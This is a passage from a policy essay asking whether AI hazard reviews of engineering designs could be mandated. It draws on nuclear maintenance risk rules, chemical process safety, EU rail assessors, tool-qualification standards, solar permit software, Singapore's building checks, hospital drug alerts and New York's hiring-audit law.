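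Under the industry guideline that the NRC endorses, a plant can use its normal work controls if the added risk is below 1 in a million. At or above that level, it takes precautions such as briefing the crew on the risk, laying out parts beforehand or keeping other work away from the remaining pump. Above 10 in a million, the plant should not voluntarily enter that state, and site procedures typically forbid such work or require the plant manager's written permission. The hypothetical repair passes the first threshold after about nine hours and the second after a little under four days, so working faster also limits the added risk.

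Doing jobs at separate times can reduce the added risk much more. If the invented plant took both pumps out of service for the same 24 hours, the added risk would be about 270 in a million. Repairing them on successive days would add about 5.4 in a million, one-fiftieth as much.

*Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* (Moreno, Tirsun and Trull, 2019) describes how a site with two reactors plans around the added risk of doing jobs at the same time. Four weeks before the work, a coordinator enters the planned jobs into a program called Equipment Out of Service, which shows their combined risk as green, yellow, orange or red. In the paper's example, taking an auxiliary feedwater pump and a cooling water pump out of service together gives a yellow result. The coordinator schedules one job after the other instead, and both become green.

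A week before the work, a risk analyst looks for jobs that the coordinator left out, especially any near the switchyard, where a mistake could cut off outside power. The director of work management must then challenge the schedule before approving it, and control-room operators review the assessment at the start of every shift. The program still depends on what people enter. The site's two reactors have separate models, so if a system that serves both goes out of service, someone has to change each model by hand. Moreno and colleagues, who work for the reactor supplier Westinghouse, describe the procedure but do not measure its effect on safety.

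The plant's own managers make the final decision, and NRC does not approve the schedule. The industry guideline accepts ordinary work-control records as proof that an assessment took place, without a written basis for each one. An inspector can therefore see who approved a yellow week, but may not find out why they thought the risk acceptable. Supporters of automated risk review want a recorded response, which is more than these records provide.

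### What the inspectors check

At a site with one reactor, inspectors examine 10 to 20 cases a year and spend 65 to 115 hours on them, or about six hours per case, according to the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026). They check that the plant assessed the risk before the work began, entered the right equipment into the software and used the software within its limits. They also walk through the plant to check that the precautions are in place and that the work hasn't created a new danger, for example by blocking a sprinkler. When equipment breaks unexpectedly, the assessment must not delay the people trying to restore it.

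The procedure also covers whether the model still matches the plant. NRC staff visited eight volunteer sites and judged that the sites generally maintained their models well enough, but the staff found gaps. At one site, a modification had given two pump rooms a common drain. Float valves had to close to keep a flood out of one of the rooms, and the model did not include the chance that they would fail to close. At another, the model assumed that one of two backup diesel generators could supply power alone. The controller actually required both to be running unless operators overrode it, and the model did not include the chance that the operators would fail to do so.

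These gaps resemble the missing valves on the diagrams at Geismar. The information the software relies on is not updated when the plant changes. The NRC added checks on parts of these models to its routine maintenance inspections only in 2026, more than 25 years after the rule took effect. From the start, a regulator that required AI reviews would need to check the drawings given to the tool.

### How NRC scores a missing or low assessment

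Suppose an inspector learns that the invented plant did its 24-hour repair without any assessment. NRC scores the lapse by its risk deficit, which is the true added risk minus the figure the plant calculated. Since this plant calculated nothing, its deficit is the full 2.7 in a million. If the true added risk is at least 10 in a million, NRC first subtracts 1 in a million, because plants don't normally have to take precautions below that level.

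The last column below applies the scale to the invented pump, assuming that the plant took no precautions.

| Risk deficit, in a million | Finding | Time out of service without an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Minor | Less than an hour |
| 0.1 to 1 | Green | Up to about 9 hours |
| 1 to 10 | White | Up to about 4 days |
| 10 to 100 | Yellow | Up to about 37 days |
| Above 100 | Red | Longer |

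The 24-hour repair is therefore a White finding. Even one recognised kind of precaution would have reduced it to Green, though a plant that doesn't know about a risk is unlikely to take any. Some repairs of this pump in the Green row would not be rated Green in practice, because inspectors ask, before calculating anything, whether a correct assessment would have changed what the plant did. For a repair of less than nine hours it would not have, so they would treat the missing assessment as minor.

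If the plant had run the software but wrongly arrived at 2 in a million, the deficit would be 0.7 in a million and the finding Green. The usual cause of a low figure is likely to be a wrong input, judging by the illustrations in NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026). In one, a plant forgets to tell its software that a backup cooling system will be out of service for 12 days. The software puts the added risk at about 1 in a million, and the true figure is 2.09 in a million. The deficit of 1.09 in a million is just enough for White. (By NRC's own formula the plant's first figure should have been nearer 0.4 in a million, but the finding would be White either way.)

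In a more serious example, the planners leave repairs in the switchyard and on a set of batteries out of the risk assessment, and the job overruns by 18 hours. Contractors are also using cranes near the switchyard. The plant had calculated a risk of 10 in a million, but the true risk is 82 in a million. After NRC's deduction, the deficit is 71 in a million, which is Yellow.

White, Yellow and Red findings lead to extra inspections, so the consequences depend on how much risk the plant failed to assess. This avoids punishing a plant heavily for missing paperwork on a harmless job, but it also lets a plant skip many assessments of low-risk work with little penalty until it skips one for high-risk work. If an inspector finds the error before the work starts, the plant has not broken the rule.

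Nobody appears to have shown that the rule has prevented accidents, and accidents are probably too rare for their number to show it. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors. If each had a yearly core-damage risk of 1 in 100,000, together they would average less than one such accident every 1,000 years. Better evidence would be how often plants reschedule work because of the software, or how the number of missed assessments has changed since 1998, but these figures don't seem to be public.

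### Why the scoring would not work for a language model

A regulator could borrow much of this arrangement for AI reviews. The plant has the duty and chooses the method, inspectors check a sample, and the penalty increases with the danger. But the scoring depends on a figure that both sides accept as true. NRC can usually get one because the plant's software runs a fixed model, which gives the same answer for the same inputs. The plant can run the missing assessment afterwards, and NRC's analysts can check the result with their own model.

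There is no formula for which hazards an AI review should list. If Williams had skipped an automated review in 2001, an inspector would have had to estimate the probability that someone would eventually heat a reboiler with its valves shut. Williams could have argued for almost any estimate, and the safety shortfall became easy to see only when the vessel burst.

The plant's software also does a narrower job than searching for hazards. Engineers have already put the possible failures into its model, and the software calculates how the total risk changes when some equipment is unavailable. If they forgot a float valve, an inspector can open the model and see that it isn't there. The only way to find out whether a language model would consider a float valve is to test it on examples.

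Another difference is who controls changes to the software. At the site that Moreno and colleagues describe, the risk group approves every change to the model and controls which computers carry it. A firm that rents access to a language model may find that the supplier has replaced it. The firm could insist on a fixed version with fixed settings, which would make the answers easier to reproduce but would not show which hazards the model overlooks.

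The maintenance rule is good evidence that a regulator can require a calculation before each job and check it with a modest number of inspection hours. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator can do the same for a search with no defined end. The hazard study that US law requires at chemical plants is a better comparison for that kind of search.

### A team and a written answer at chemical plants

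The process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires a team with expertise in engineering and in running the process to carry out the hazard analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience of the process being studied, and one must know the analysis method. The team must consider past incidents, the consequences if safeguards fail, the location of buildings and human error, among other things. A tool could prepare material for the team, but a firm could not meet the rule by running a tool alone.

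The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations promptly and document how it did so. It must write down what it will do and by when, tell the affected workers, and keep the study and the resolutions for as long as the process exists. This is very close to requiring a recorded response, and it is more than the nuclear rule requires.

The employer may also refuse a recommendation. Under the enforcement guidance of OSHA, which administers the rule, the employer needs written evidence for one of four grounds:

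- the team's analysis contains factual errors
- the recommendation isn't necessary to protect employees or contractors
- another measure would protect them well enough
- the recommendation is infeasible

A rule on AI findings could adopt this list almost unchanged. It gives the engineer a legitimate way to dismiss a false alarm, and each ground is a claim that another engineer can examine. Engineers would probably use the first ground most often, because many AI findings have proved invalid in tests. They could answer many of these invalid findings in a line, such as "this valve is on the outlet and can't fill the tank".

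A firm that changes its process between studies must have a written procedure for considering the technical basis of the change and its effect on safety before going ahead, unless it is only replacing a part with an equivalent one. But the rule does not require a team or a recognised study method for this step, so a firm could use a checklist like the one at Williams.

The evidence that these rules improve safety is weak. Reported accidents at plants under the Environmental Protection Agency's similar rule have fallen since the 2000s, but technology, ownership and reporting changed over the same years, and there is no comparable group of plants without the rule. The deficient studies in Baybutt's review and the recommendation that Williams wrongly marked "Complete" show that neither a compulsory study nor a written resolution guarantees a safe plant.

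### An independent assessor on European railways

European Union regulation 402/2013 requires a risk review when a railway company or supplier, called the proposer, wants to change the railway's equipment, operations or organisation. The proposer has to identify the hazards and show that it controls each one, either by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the change with a similar system that is already acceptably safe, or by estimating the risk directly. It keeps a hazard record of each hazard, the measures against it and the people responsible for those measures. Someone outside the project also has to examine the review.

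An assessment body then examines whether the proposer applied the process properly and whether the results are suitable, and writes a safety assessment report. The body can be part of the proposer's own organisation, but it must be independent of the project and accredited or officially recognised. The proposer still makes the decision, but must justify and document any disagreement with the report. A later investigator can then read both the assessment body's reasons and the proposer's.

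Requiring an assessor for AI reviews would put a competent person between the tool and the engineer who has to answer its findings. The assessor could check whether the tool had the right drawings and whether the engineer's reasons hold up, and look for hazards that both missed. Omission errors are the hardest to catch by requiring engineers to answer findings, and an assessor is probably the most direct remedy. Assessors are also expensive. Spending four hours on each of 500 changes a year would take 2,000 hours, more than a full-time job.

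The regulation limits the work by requiring the full process only for significant changes. The proposer judges significance from the consequences of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, how easily it can monitor and reverse the change, and other recent changes to the same system. If it decides that a change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the decision. The decision is therefore made by the party with the most to gain from avoiding the full process. The fabricator of the Hyatt rods could easily have called the change simple and familiar, although an honest answer about the consequences of a failure would have shown that it was significant.

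No study appears to have isolated the regulation's effect on safety. European railways were already getting safer before it applied, and all member states came under the same rules, so there is no obvious comparison group. The case for an independent assessor rests mostly on reasoning about conflicts of interest, which is plausible but has not been properly tested here.

### When engineers may rely on a tool

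All these rules assume that the review is worth having. Several industries have narrower standards, for what is called tool qualification, that set out the evidence engineers need before they may rely on a software tool's output.

In aviation, DO-330 applies to tools used in making aircraft software. A tool needs qualification when it replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels is for tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's most critical software, and the lightest is for tools that could at worst fail to detect one. An error-detection tool faces stricter demands if the manufacturer also uses its results to justify dropping other checks on critical software. The manufacturer assembles the evidence, and the aviation authority decides whether to accept it.

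This distinction fits the modest rule well. If engineers do all their usual reviews and then run an AI tool as a second look, they don't count a lack of warnings from the tool as evidence of safety, so by aviation's logic the tool needs no qualification. If the firm stops checking pressure relief by hand because the tool covers it, the firm needs evidence that the tool finds pressure-relief faults. A mandate could let firms add a reviewing tool freely but require them to qualify it for any check they drop.

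Under ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, a company judges whether a fault in a software tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or let one go undetected, and how likely somebody is to prevent or catch that error. If somebody is very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise the company can qualify the tool with evidence such as a good record of past use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed it, or tests of the tool itself.

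The second judgement is difficult because it is about people. A company could class a hazard tool as low concern because an engineer reads every report, but the students in Skitka's study missed two-fifths of the events that their aid failed to announce. An engineer can also stop searching for hazards without anyone deciding to drop that check. Siddique argues that qualifying the tool alone is not enough, and that the way people and AI work together should be qualified too.

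IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control systems, separates tools that can put errors into the final software from tools that can only fail to reveal them. It also requires engineers to qualify each new version of such a tool, although they can reuse earlier evidence if they show that the differences don't matter. Suppliers can list what changed in a conventional program, but they can't list every way in which a new language model's answers will differ, so the sensible course is to repeat the tests for each new model.

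To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1 in 100 flaws of a certain kind, the supplier would have to plant about 300 such flaws and the tool would have to find them all. The supplier would have to repeat this for every important kind of flaw after every change of model. That is feasible for a narrow task, such as finding each vessel that a valve can cut off from its pressure relief, because testers can specify the right answer. Nobody can write a similar specification for "find all the hazards", so an AI tool could perhaps be qualified for a list of defined checks, with its open-ended findings treated as extra suggestions.

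As with the rail regulation, direct evidence that tool qualification prevents accidents is hard to find. Airliner software has a very good safety record, but manufacturers also test and review it heavily, and no one seems to have measured how much the tool rules contribute.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, including AI-based tools. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which distinguishes AI that is part of a safety system from AI that engineers use only to develop one. The report also classifies AI by whether existing safety standards can cover it. A large language model would probably not be in the class those standards cover most easily, since engineers can't trace its answers back to a design.

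*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC's proposed overhaul of its US reactor rules, does not list the maintenance rule among its major changes. It would, however, let plants change some safety analysis methods without the NRC review they now need, provided they run an accepted programme for verifying and validating their models and estimating the models' uncertainty. This condition suits physical calculations, which engineers can compare with measurements, but a plant that wanted the same freedom for an AI hazard review would first have to decide what to compare the review with.

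## What happened when automated checks became compulsory

The nuclear and chemical rules require a firm to assess its risks but let it choose the software. Governments have gone further for home solar permits in California, building plans in Singapore and drug orders in American hospitals, where they have required, or paid for, a particular kind of automated system. These systems compare a proposal with prewritten rules and do not search for unforeseen hazards, but their use shows how officials, designers and doctors behave once automated checking is compulsory.

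### Solar permits in California

SolarAPP+ is a website that reviews designs for solar panels on house roofs. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed it with local governments and the solar industry, and launched it in July 2021. A contractor enters the specifications, and the software checks that it can handle that type of system and that the design meets the code. If so, it approves the design at once, and the contractor gets a permit without anyone at the city reading it. The software also produces a checklist that a city inspector uses to examine the finished installation.

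Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 379* (2022) made this kind of software compulsory for most Californian cities and counties. They must run an online platform that checks home solar systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts, with or without a battery, and issues permits in real time. Places with more than 50,000 people had until 30 September 2023 to comply, and smaller ones had another year. Cities with fewer than 5,000 people are exempt, as are counties with fewer than 150,000 and all the cities in them. Local governments must offer the platform, but contractors can still apply in the ordinary way.

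The legislature wanted more solar panels installed more quickly. Its findings mention fees, delays and clean-energy targets, but not safety. Cities must report each year how many permits they issue and for what kinds of system, but those figures won't show whether the software approves bad designs.

The law also ties cities to software that someone else updates. Their platforms must handle whatever SolarAPP+ can process, and the law defines SolarAPP+ as its most recent version, so when the software's owner adds a new type of battery, every covered city has to approve it automatically. NREL, a public laboratory, handed the software to a non-profit, the SolarAPP Foundation, in December 2024. Batteries are already part of a much larger share of SolarAPP+ projects. They were in about a quarter of the 2023 projects, and in 27,375 of the 37,393 permits counted in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024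 Data)* (2026), published by NREL under its new name, NLR.

The requirement led more local authorities to adopt the software. Of the 97 that had fully adopted it by the end of 2023, more than 70 did so in the last months of that year. In *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024) attribute this largely to the Californian law. The typical project reviewed by the software passed its final inspection 33 business days after application, compared with 47.5 for projects reviewed by city staff.

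It is much less clear whether the installations were better. Cook, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2022), in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review*, looked at 2021 permits in seven places and found that 17 percent of SolarAPP+ projects failed at least one inspection, against 27 percent of other projects. They call the failure rates "not significantly different" in the summary, but in the body they report a significantly lower rate in three of the seven places and a significantly higher one in Menifee, California. In Tucson, which had the most data, the rate was about 10 percentage points lower, give or take two.

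*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2022 Data)* (Cook, Yu and colleagues, 2023) still found that SolarAPP+ projects failed inspections about 29 percent less often than others. In the 2023 data, however, 35 percent of SolarAPP+ projects across 11 places failed an inspection, compared with 29 percent of other projects. Phoenix, the heaviest user, accounts for the reversal; without it, the figures are 23 percent for SolarAPP+ projects and 26 percent for the others.

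All of these comparisons have a selection problem. SolarAPP+ accepts only standard systems, so city staff still review systems with awkward roofs or unusual wiring. Suppose that simple systems fail 17 percent of the time and complicated ones 32 percent, however the design is reviewed. If every SolarAPP+ project is simple and two-thirds of the others are complicated, the failure rates would be 17 and 27 percent, the same as in 2021, even though the software improved nothing. Contractors who choose the software may also differ from those who don't. Cook and colleagues warn that they did not control for such differences.

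Failed inspections are a poor measure of design review. In 2023, 78 percent of the identified failures among SolarAPP+ projects involved bad workmanship, which a design check could not have prevented. Another 13 percent or so were mostly missed appointments. The inspector also works from a checklist that the software produced, so the inspector may not notice if the software has applied a code rule incorrectly.

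### Building models in Singapore

Singapore has made the submission compulsory but kept the automated check as an aid. Its CORENET X platform replaces separate applications to several agencies with one coordinated submission, built around a three-dimensional model of the building. The platform's checker tests whether the file is readable, then whether the model is complete and its parts line up. According to CORENET X's *About Submission Portal*, the checker so far covers the quality of the model, and regulatory checks will follow. These will compare the design with selected regulations to find problems such as too little headroom or undersized bicycle parking, two examples given by Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA).

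BCA's *FAQ on New Data Requirements and Technology* describes the checker as largely rules-based, with AI left for later. The checker covers what BCA calls deterministic rules, which concern geometry and space, and officials check everything else by hand. If an agency has waived a requirement, the software does not reject the design for breaking it. This avoids the problem Seattle had when its permit software required land surveys that staff had waived. Designers get a list of breaches and correct them themselves.

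The platform does block some actions, but only at the file level. CORENET X's *Release Notes* (2026) record that since March designers can't start a quality check while the model contains errors or a preliminary check is unfinished. The platform also limits how many trial checks a project may run, to reduce the load on its servers. A rule requiring an AI review of every small change would also have to allow for limited server capacity.

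The checker can check only what the model contains. BCA lets engineers supply the details of structural connections as flat drawings, outside the model. If the Hyatt Regency's designers had submitted the walkways this way, a tool that read only the model would have found the beams and rods in the right places but could not have checked the connections between them, which were too weak.

In July 2026 Singapore's Building and Construction Authority narrowed its plan to make CORENET X compulsory. Its *Circular for Updates to CORENET X Implementation Plan* had set a starting date of 1 October 2025 for new projects of 30,000 square metres or more, and 1 October 2026 for all new projects. After reviewing early projects and hearing from the industry, the authority kept the second date but applied it only to projects of at least 5,000 square metres. It had found that the benefits were greater for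 large, complex projects, which involve more agencies. For smaller projects, often the work of firms with few staff, the costs of compulsion "may outweigh the benefits".

The new threshold brings in only about 50 medium-sized projects a year, according to The Straits Times' *Designing buildings with maintenance features can help cut upkeep, manpower costs*. Smaller projects are exempt from the platform and use the older submission system, but agencies still review them.

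The problem was the cost of taking part. BCA did not say that the checks were wrong or that small buildings were safe. The earlier circular had noted that small consultancies might not have had enough projects to practise on while the platform was voluntary. AI tools that read ordinary drawings might avoid much of the cost, because nobody would have to rebuild the design in a special format, but a small firm would still have to learn the tool and answer its findings. BCA has published no figures on whether the platform has reduced design errors, so Singapore's experience mainly shows how a mandate can lose support among the firms that have to follow it.

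### Drug-order warnings in American hospitals

Hospitals have the longest and best-measured record with compulsory warnings. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software compares the order with the patient's other drugs and allergies, and sometimes with blood tests, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. Under a 2009 law, the US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. From 2011, hospitals had to keep their drug interaction and allergy checks switched on for the whole reporting period to qualify. Those that did not qualify later faced cuts in their Medicare payments. Hospitals could meet the condition regardless of how doctors responded to the warnings.

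Doctors dismissed most of the automated warnings about drug safety. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed research from before the incentives and found override rates of 49 to 96 percent. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that doctors had overridden 52.6 percent of 157,483 warnings. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53 percent appropriate. By that estimate, out of every 100 warnings, doctors heeded about 47, rightly dismissed about 28 and wrongly dismissed about 25.

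Doctors were right to override some kinds of warning far more often than others, which the averages don't show. They overrode 77 percent of allergy warnings and 78 percent of warnings to adjust a dose for poor kidney function. But 92 percent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, against 12 percent of the kidney ones. A regulator who saw only the override rates could not have known that the allergy warnings were mostly useless and that doctors were mostly ignoring good advice about kidney doses.

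This matters for a rule that requires a recorded response, because a firm's rate of overruled findings would be the easiest figure to collect. A high rate could mean a bad tool or careless engineers. To find out which, someone would have to read a sample of the designs, as Nanji and colleagues did with patients' records.

#### Testing the warnings with invented patients

Hospitals can also find out what their software misses. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large employers, runs a test in which staff enter orders for invented patients into the hospital's own system and record which orders produce a warning. Some of the orders would seriously injure or kill a real patient. The test is similar to planting known flaws in engineering drawings.

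Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018*, analysed test results from more than 2,300 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018. After years of federal payments, the systems still let through about a third of the potentially harmful test orders.

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
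|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced, such as doses adjusted for kidney function | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| All | 53.9% | 65.6% |

The basic checks, which include the ones the government required, improved by about as many points as the advanced checks. But the share of dangerous orders missed fell by half for the basic checks and by only a quarter for the advanced ones. These figures don't show whether the incentives caused the improvement in the basic checks. Hospitals also chose whether to take the test, so those that took it may have been more careful than average.

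Hospitals running the same supplier's software also got quite different scores, because each hospital decides which warnings to switch on. This suggests that an engineering regulator would need test results from the tool as each firm has set it up, not just from one test at the supplier's office.

A test like this can also reward excessive warnings. Co, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *The Tradeoffs Between Safety and Alert Fatigue*, studied the 2017 and 2018 tests, which included some orders that did not deserve a warning. Hospitals whose systems warned about at least one of these orders scored about three points higher overall than the others. Some apparently scored well by warning about nearly everything. The systems caught 78.8 percent of the fatal test orders in 2017 and 83.0 percent in 2018, when they still missed about one in six.

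A record system can give good warnings and still be tolerable to use. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen et al., 2023) compared 112 hospitals and found that those whose staff rated their record systems more highly also tended to score better on the safety test. This is only a correlation, and well-run hospitals may do better on both.

#### When the software blocked the order

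Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger measure in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who also take a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the usual arrangements or to software that almost completely blocked orders for the two drugs together.

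Clinicians gave up the combination in 57 percent of cases (111 of 194) when the software blocked it, compared with 14 percent (20 of 148) under the usual arrangements. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The interaction is well known and easy to define, and the software identified it correctly, but the rule was still wrong for some patients.

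#### Whether patients were safer

Researchers have tried to measure harm in hospitals, which nobody seems to have done for the solar or Singapore systems. *The Effectiveness of Computerized Order Entry at Reducing Preventable Adverse Drug Events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of hospitals that moved from paper to computer ordering and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with computers. But computer ordering also removes illegible handwriting and missing doses, so the warnings can't account for the whole reduction.

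*Relationship Between Medication Event Rates and the Leapfrog Computerized Physician Order Entry Evaluation Tool* (Leung, Keohane and colleagues, 2013) linked harm more directly to the Leapfrog test. It reviewed the records of 1,000 patients at a handful of community hospitals and found that a score five points higher was associated with 43 percent fewer preventable injuries. At that rate, the national rise of nearly 12 points between 2009 and 2018 would have cut such injuries by almost three-quarters, which is hard to believe. With so few hospitals, other differences between them probably explain much of the effect. The direction of the result is encouraging, but its size is not reliable enough for planning.

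### How the cases compare

The checks differ in ways that matter for engineering.

| | Solar permits | Singapore building models | Drug orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is compulsory | Cities must offer instant automated permits | Larger new projects must use the platform | Hospitals had to switch warnings on to earn federal payments |
| How exact the rules are | Very, and unusual systems go to city staff | Very, and officials check the rest by hand | The rule is exact, but its importance depends on the patient |
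| False alarms | No published rate found | No published rate found | Common, with more than half of overrides appropriate in one large study |
| Power to block | Withholds the instant permit, but a contractor can apply to the city | Blocks only unfinished or faulty files | Usually none |
| Measured harm | None, only delays and failed inspections | None | Some, with weak evidence on the warnings' own effect |

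The solar software works smoothly largely because its makers limited which systems it reviews. The criteria are exact, and a person reviews any system that doesn't meet them. A language model has no such limit and will list hazards for any drawing, including one it has badly misunderstood. A mandate could set a limit by covering only defined checks, but that rule would be much narrower than most supporters have in mind.

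### What to expect from a required AI review

The drug warnings are the closest of the three to an AI review, because an expert gets a finding, weighs it against the particular case and can dismiss it. Of every 100 warnings in Nanji and colleagues' study, 72 should have been heeded, and doctors overrode 25 of those, assuming that the warnings they did heed were all sound. If engineers did the same, they would dismiss about a third of the findings they should have acted on. In the hypothetical firm with 114 warnings, 16 of them real, they would act on ten or eleven of the 16.

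Engineers might well do worse than the doctors. The doctors were right to dismiss only about 28 percent of their warnings, whereas 86 percent of the firm's warnings are false. People who get that many false warnings probably pay less attention to each one. But engineers usually have hours rather than seconds to respond, and they can often settle a question with a calculation. A finding about a doubled load is also harder to dismiss than the tenth allergy warning of the morning.

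AI reviews could produce fewer false alarms than the older hospital software if they use more context. A conventional drug check applies its rule to every patient and usually can't tell that a particular patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. A language model that read the whole record could take that into account and give no warning. Similarly, an AI reviewer might see that a valve is on the outlet and can't cause the overflow that a standard checklist would flag. But the model would have to judge which risks are important, and models did badly at this in the tests on car hazards. The engineer also couldn't question a warning that the model wrongly withheld, because there would be no record of it.

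The warfarin trial is the best evidence on gates. A block changed behaviour about four times as often as the usual arrangements did, which supporters of a gate can fairly cite. But it also weakened the case for gates, even though the rule was about as clear as medical rules get. Delay should do less harm in the design of a new plant than in a hospital ward, because engineers can usually wait a day while somebody settles a disputed finding. An emergency repair is much more like the ward. If a rule includes any gate, the gate should cover a few well-defined dangers, and someone competent should be able to lift it within minutes.

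None of the three cases involved an AI system searching for hazards that nobody had listed, so they can't show whether such searches would find anything useful. They also don't show whether people search less once a check is compulsory. The solar software replaced the city's design reviewer, whereas the modest rule would add software to the engineers' own review. The hospital studies count the warnings that doctors ignored, but not the problems they failed to look for because no warning appeared. Leapfrog's test comes closest because it shows which dangerous orders produce no warning, but it doesn't test whether doctors catch those orders themselves.

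Harm would be harder to measure in engineering than in hospitals. Leung and colleagues could compare injury rates using 1,000 patients because drug injuries are common. Serious plant accidents are too rare for such a comparison, so a legislature would have to count something else, such as later design corrections.

It could also introduce the rule in a way that allows comparison, as California did, apparently by accident. Places just above 50,000 people had to adopt automated permits a year before places just below, and the smallest didn't have to at all. Researchers could compare how inspection failures changed in each group. This would deal with most of the selection problem, because the law set the date rather than the contractor or the city. Nobody appears to have done this, and the law's annual reports do not include the inspection results researchers would need.

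## How a requirement would be enforced

Anyone can check whether a Californian city has an online permit platform, but a risk review happens inside a firm, and outsiders can't tell a careful review from one that nobody read. New York City has tried to regulate something almost as hard to observe, and the result is the clearest evidence of what happens when a law requires a check that hardly anyone inspects.

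### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening job applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for racial and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

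The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so the law may cover only one of two employers using identical software. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or did the audit but didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

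Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits and about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

New York City mostly waited for complaints to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of that enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had a workbook for such checks but didn't use it. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)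 adds that the department received very few complaints and made little use of help from the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September the department also announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases across all its work. It is too early to know whether any of these steps have made more employers comply.

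### Which decisions trigger the review

The scope of a rule for engineers should not depend on something only the firm can see. Precedents set their scope by project size (Singapore), a list of dangerous substances (American chemical plants) or the firm's own view of whether a change is significant (European railways). A size test would have missed the hanger rods, the list misses more than half of the accidents Baybutt counted, and relying on the firm's own view invites null compliance.

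A few yes-or-no questions about consequences would work better. Could someone die if this part failed, or if a person left it in the wrong position? Does the change affect what holds up a load, relieves pressure or shuts down a machine? The Williams reviewers were assessing valves that sat between a reboiler and its relief valve, so they could hardly have answered no to the second question.

Firms will still treat some changes as exempt from review when they aren't, so the rule needs a register of every change, including the ones the firm considers exempt, with the name of whoever decided whether each one needed review. At two minutes per entry, a plant that makes 500 changes a year would spend about 17 hours a year on the register. Inspectors can then sample the exempt changes, which New York's inspectors had no way of doing. The register also makes it easier to spot a firm that splits one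 dangerous change into several that look harmless.

### What the review covers and what the tool must show first

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's rules also don't specify whether an auditor should test a hiring tool alone or the whole hiring decision it feeds into.

An audit's result can depend on whether it tests overall selection rates or each stage of selection. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered and 49.8 percent of those hired. A test of overall selection rates, the kind New York requires, would have found no significant disparity, but following applicants through each stage found five disparities. In shortlisting for full-time jobs, one sex's rate was 76 percent of the other's.

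A review of a new valve can meet the requirement even if it considers only the valve. The rule should therefore define a boundary for the review, such as the changed part and everything that shares its load, pressure or power supply. It should also list the tasks the review must perform within that boundary, such as finding vessels cut off from their pressure relief, because an inspector needs a list to check whether the review is complete.

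Regulators could accept the supplier's assurance that the tool does these tasks, require a public test before sale, or require each firm to test the tool as installed. American hospitals got very different results from the same supplier's software, which is a reason to test on site. Before first use and after each change of model, a regulator could send each firm about 20 designs, some with planted flaws, and ask for the tool's results. Twenty designs are far too few to certify a tool, but they would expose one that can't read scanned drawings, or one that an employee has set to report only the worst hazards. If five of the designs each contained a cut-off vessel, a tool that misses half of all such vessels would have only a 3 percent chance of finding all five.

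### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already sets requirements for some AI systems that affect safety, but it probably wouldn't cover most reviewing tools. Its strict rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in either of two ways.

One route is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a pressure vessel, that an outside body must assess before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as part of a product or AI system that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. A review tool serves to reduce risks, but it stays in the design office and is not part of the vessel. Software that checks whether the vessel has a relief valve is therefore not high-risk, although software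 that controls the valve could be.

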